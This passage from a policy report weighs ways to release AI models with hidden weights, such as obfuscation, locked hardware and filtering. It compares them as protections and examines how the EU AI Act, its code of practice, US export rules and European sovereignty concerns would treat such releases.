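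Casper and colleagues come closest to discussing this approach. They consider locking a model to approved hardware and publishing an encrypted model whose inputs only the developer can encrypt, but they don't cover program obfuscation. They treat both methods as possible steps towards an open release and expect them to help safety only in niche applications. They object that the special equipment for hardware locks may be too expensive for smaller developers, and they doubted homomorphic encryption, the method behind the encrypted model, because existing systems could practically handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. Belfort's Bel-0 service has since weakened that second objection by running an 8-billion-parameter model on encrypted prompts, but it doesn't hide the weights from the computer running the model.

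### The five protections compared

Hiding weights controls who can use or change a model, while filtering changes what the model knows. The table compares the methods at their best. The obfuscation column assumes a perfect scheme that nobody has built, and the staged release column applies only until the developer publishes the weights.

| Protection against | Perfect obfuscation | Protected hardware | Filtered open weights | Open weights trained to resist tampering | Staged release, before publication |
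|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering the weights | Yes | Yes, unless someone defeats the chip | No | No | Yes, except from vetted researchers |
| Running unlicensed copies | No | Yes, through control of the key | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, but users can distil the model | Yes, but users can distil the model | No, but restoring missing knowledge takes more work | Only briefly | The developer can monitor or refuse it |
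| Removing safeguards | Harder, though attackers have unlimited attempts | Harder, and the developer can require updates | Refusals are easy to remove, but missing knowledge stays missing for longer | Only briefly | Harder, and the developer can repair filters |
| Unmonitored use | No | Only if the approved software reports misuse | No | No | Yes |

Staged release does best in the table because the model is still on the developer's servers, the arrangement the hospital wanted to avoid. Once the weights are public, every entry in that column becomes "No", except for any filtering or tamper resistance the developer built in.

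Filtering does poorly on most rows, but it limits the damage when the other protections fail. Someone who extracts a filtered model from a hospital's server still has to teach it the missing biology. A developer could therefore both filter a model and hide its weights.

Filtering has the drawback of removing knowledge for everyone. Two of the teams filtered out medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so a hospital would have no use for their models. A real filter would be narrower, but a team treating infectious diseases might still need some of what it removed. Hidden weights would let the developer keep that knowledge in the model and restrict who can use it, but if the protection failed, anyone who stole the weights would get that knowledge too.

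## How do laws and governments treat a model distributed with hidden weights?

European and American rules mostly classify models by whether the public can get the weights. A model with hidden weights is hard to classify because its holder has a working copy but can't access the weights.

The EU's AI Act still applies to a model whose weights are hidden. The Act puts duties on anyone who places a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, on the EU market. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) lists public downloads, physical copies and copying a model "onto a customer's own infrastructure" as ways of placing a model on the market. A model supplied as a sealed file on a download site or on a locked server in a hospital would therefore count. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and only the EU's courts can give a binding one.

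### The relief for open-source models

The EU AI Act doesn't require developers of free and open-source models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare information for companies that build on the model, or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

To qualify, the developer must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model without paying. The developer must also make the parameters, "including the weights", "publicly available". A sealed file that anyone can download probably fails this last condition, even though it contains the weights. The Commission's guidelines require the developer to publish the information in a form that "enables access, usage, modification, and distribution of the model", and users can't freely modify weights that are hidden from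 them.

The guidelines don't discuss how this relief applies to obfuscation or locked hardware. The table covers a free obfuscated file and a model that needs a key from the developer, and its conclusions are inferred from the guidelines' conditions.

| Condition | Free obfuscated file | Model locked to approved hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may obtain it | Met | Probably not met, because the key service chooses who can run it |
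| Anyone may use it | Met, if the licence sets no limits | Doubtful, if the key expires or limits the number of answers |
| Anyone may modify it | Not met | Not met |
| Anyone may pass it on | Met | Not met, because a copy is useless without another key |
| No payment | Met | Not met, if users must pay for the key service |
| Public weights | Not met | Not met |

A model loses the relief if users lack any one of the four rights. The Commission also treats a model as paid if users must buy a service "without which the model would not work or be accessible". A paid key service closely fits that description.

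The Tiered Language Models described earlier have a better chance of qualifying. Their developer publishes every weight but keeps secret the key that unlocks certain abilities. Users could modify and share the public version as they liked. The Commission also allows developers to sell premium versions with advanced features, as long as the open model remains free to use. The public version might therefore qualify even if the developer sells the key, although the Commission has not ruled on such a case.

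Developers with the most reason to hide their weights gain little from the relief, because it doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, whose harms could spread across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of such models have extra safety and security duties even if the model is open-source. For a smaller model, losing the relief means more paperwork, but it doesn't make the release illegal.

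An amendment to the EU's AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. An unofficial guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes, none of which affects the Act's open-source relief. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

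### If the hospital fine-tunes the model

A customer who changes a model enough can become legally responsible for the new version. The European Commission's rough test is whether the change took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A customer may not know how much computing was used to train a closed model. If the customer can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

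No hospital is likely to come close. Fine-tuning takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. For a model with 100 billion weights and 100 million tokens of medical reports, that comes to

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations,

which is about 55,000 times below the limit.

A hospital that fine-tunes a sealed model may not be the one that legally modifies it. In a footnote about fine-tuning through an API, the Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model. If the hospital supplies the examples but only the developer's sealed program can change the weights, the developer could be responsible for the result. Developers would then have a reason to leave out fine-tuning or to insist on checking the examples.

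### Must the developer protect copies on customers' premises?

The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for removing a model from the systemic-risk category, so a developer can't avoid the systemic-risk rules by sealing its model's weights. The developer may still count safeguards towards its duty to reduce the risk.

The European Commission (2025) also published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they meet these duties. The experts who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter said in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they expected only 5 to 15 companies to need it. They also warned that the 10²⁵ threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

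Companies that sign the chapter promise to protect a model against theft "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Selling a copy to a hospital does neither, so the promise should still apply to the copy on the hospital's server. This is an inference, because the chapter's security measures don't mention customers' premises. The detailed list of measures covers "unreleased" parameters, which the glossary doesn't define. Parameters probably still count as unreleased after a sale, because the promise ends only with public download or deletion, but someone could argue that a model is released once customers have it.

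Some of the listed measures fit protected deployment well. Others assume that the developer controls the building.

| Measure in the code | On a hospital's own server |
|---|---|
| Keep a register of every device and place where the weights are stored | Possible if the hospital reports backups and moved machines |
| Raise an alert if someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device | Difficult, because the hospital can copy the encrypted file offline |
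| Encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and keep the keys in a security chip | Already part of most designs |
| Decrypt them only in temporary memory, for legitimate use | Possible with an approved loading program |
| Use confidential computing "as appropriate" | The basis of the whole arrangement |
| Admit only necessary staff to the machines, and inspect the site | Depends on the hospital's cooperation |

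A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. For example, Anthropic or Google could propose sealed racks instead of control over the building. Perfect obfuscation might also count as a way to prevent access to weights during use. But a developer who published an obfuscated file couldn't keep a register of the copies or control who had physical access to them.

The code is also vague about whom the developer must keep out. It defines outside attackers as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, but start without access to the target organisation. A hospital technician already has access to the server and would need far less money for the memory attacks described earlier. The technician could fall under the code's separate category of insiders with access to sensitive resources. The code also covers "other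 expected threat actors", which should include a customer who has the developer's server in their building.

### A public file with secret weights

It is unclear whether posting an obfuscated file on a public website makes the parameters "publicly available for download". If it does, the developer's promise to protect them ends when the file is posted. Otherwise, the developer has to keep protecting weights that are on thousands of strangers' computers. The second reading makes more sense, because the weights can still be stolen as long as they are secret.

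The answer also affects other companies, because the code exempts a model from its security measures if it is less capable than at least one model with publicly downloadable parameters. If a developer published a highly capable model in obfuscated form and the Commission treated its parameters as public, every less capable closed model would become exempt, even though nobody could read or retrain the published model. The exemption makes sense only if the public can use the published weights, because thieves then gain little from stealing the weights of a weaker model.

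The exemption may already cover much of the market for ordinary closed models. The best open-weight models are only months behind the strongest closed ones, so many companies' models are probably weaker than some open-weight model. A developer that places such a model on customers' premises would have no duty under this part of the code to hide its weights, though it might still want to for commercial reasons.

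### Thefts, recalls and inspections

If someone extracted the weights of a systemic-risk model from a hospital's server and the developer noticed, the developer would probably have to report the theft. The Commission's guidelines count the exfiltration of a model's parameters as a serious incident.

The Commission can also require a developer to recall a model from the market. The developer could enforce a recall on locked servers by refusing to renew the key, but not on open weights or an obfuscated file that runs without the developer's permission. Regulators therefore have a reason to prefer locked hardware to obfuscation, though the Commission has not said that it does.

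Outside evaluators can still inspect a model whose weights are hidden. Under the code, qualified evaluators should get adequate access to a model, including its internal activity where appropriate and a version with the fewest safeguards. After the model's release, the developer may give them access on-premises or on hardware it supplies. This is the closest the chapter comes to describing a locked server, but the hardware is for evaluators rather than paying customers.

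### The United States

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on powerful models with widely available weights. The agency advised the government not to restrict these models yet, but to collect evidence of their risks and be ready to act. The advice concerned weights that anyone could download, so it doesn't settle how to treat models with hidden weights.

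In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued its "AI diffusion" rule, which required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them. The rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, much as the EU's code does. In May 2025, just before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and promised a replacement.

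In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models but left developers to decide how to release their models. One of its reasons for encouraging open weights was that many businesses and governments have sensitive data they can't send to the vendor of a closed model. Protected deployment would meet that need without opening the weights. It would do less for the plan's other aims, such as helping academic researchers.

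An executive order from the same month set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI, including chips, data-centre equipment, models and security measures. A locked server containing an American model would suit such a package, but this is an inference. Neither the plan nor the order addresses releasing models with hidden weights.

### Is a locked server abroad an export?

Suppose an American developer installs a locked server in a German hospital while a rule like the one from January 2025 is in force. The chips may need an export licence. Whether the weights also need one depends on how the authorities treat encryption.

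US export regulations define an export as sending an item out of the country in any manner. Since 2016, sending encrypted data abroad has not counted as an export if the data stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, nobody else gets the means to decrypt it, and nobody deliberately stores it in certain countries, including China and Russia. Under a separate provision, giving someone a decryption key can require the same licence as giving them the data, if the sender knows that this would release the data without permission.

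The developer could therefore probably send the encrypted file to Germany without it counting as an export. But an export may occur when the key service releases the key and the server decrypts the weights in Germany. The developer could argue that it has released nothing, because only a sealed program has the key and no foreigner can read the weights. The government could reply that an export doesn't require anyone to read the item, and that the exception for encryption no longer applies once the weights are decrypted abroad.

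The government's argument seems stronger, especially if the developer knows that the hospital could open the server and extract the weights. But this is an interpretation of general rules written before anyone sold locked language models, so a developer would be wise to ask the Commerce Department before shipping. Hosted access avoids the question for the weights, because they stay in the United States and only prompts and answers cross the border.

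An obfuscated file runs without a key, so sending it privately to a foreign customer would be an export of working software. If the developer posted it publicly, its treatment under the January 2025 rule would have depended on whether weights nobody can read count as published. The same question arises under the EU's code.

### Tiers of openness

*Beyond the Binary* is by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It appeared online in February 2026 but covers the rules as they stood in July 2025.

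| Place | What the researchers found in mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| EU | One of the most comprehensive approaches, covering both advanced models and open weights, with a voluntary code to help developers comply |
| United States | Voluntary risk guidelines, no binding rules specific to open weights, and growing official support for American leadership in open models |
| China | Binding rules for generative AI services, open or closed, that focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights |
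| United Kingdom | A government institute that tests advanced models, but no rules specific to open weights |

They found no common standard for deciding when a developer may safely publish weights, so one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one. Their example is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic kept closed and flagged as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of its updated R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison is only suggestive, because general benchmarks don't measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon.

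The researchers propose that a model's openness should depend on its demonstrated safety. AI safety institutes would set risk thresholds and test models against them, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry. Most models could remain open. If a model exceeds the thresholds but still has clear scientific value, its developer could let vetted researchers download the weights, as some medical databases do with patients' data. Other users could experiment in a "sandbox", a controlled environment without access to the raw weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

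Protected deployment could fill a gap between the vetted download and the sandbox. Weights on a locked server would be harder to leak than a downloaded copy, and a hospital could keep its records in the building instead of sending them to a sandbox on someone else's machine. The researchers mention a related technique, Deep-Lock, which encrypts a model's parameters so that only authorised users can modify it, but they consider such methods early-stage.

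They are also sceptical of licences as a safeguard, citing allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models despite the licence's ban on military use. Hidden weights would let a developer enforce some licence terms technically. A ban on fine-tuning would be easier to enforce than a ban on military use, because an offline model can't reliably identify its user.

### What do governments want on their own soil?

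Governments mean more by sovereignty than keeping data inside the country. In October 2025, the European Commission published a framework for judging how independent a cloud service is. Its criteria include whether foreign laws can apply to the supplier, whether Europeans could run and maintain the service without the supplier, and where the technology comes from.

A locked American model in a European data centre would do well on data location but poorly on the other criteria. Local staff might run the machines, but they couldn't repair or improve the model, and American law would still bind its developer. An obfuscated file would be less vulnerable to a sudden cut-off, though Europeans couldn't maintain it either. Open weights give a government more control. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Mistral presents its open-weight models as a way for France to gain sovereignty in AI.

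The power to switch off a model creates the sharpest conflict. The European Commission can order a recall, which works best if somebody can withhold the key needed to run the model. But a European ministry may fear that the US government could order an American developer to withhold the same key during a trade dispute. A European body could hold the key instead and obey only European recall orders. The developer would then have to trust that body not to use the key to take the weights, and the US government might treat handing over the key as an export.
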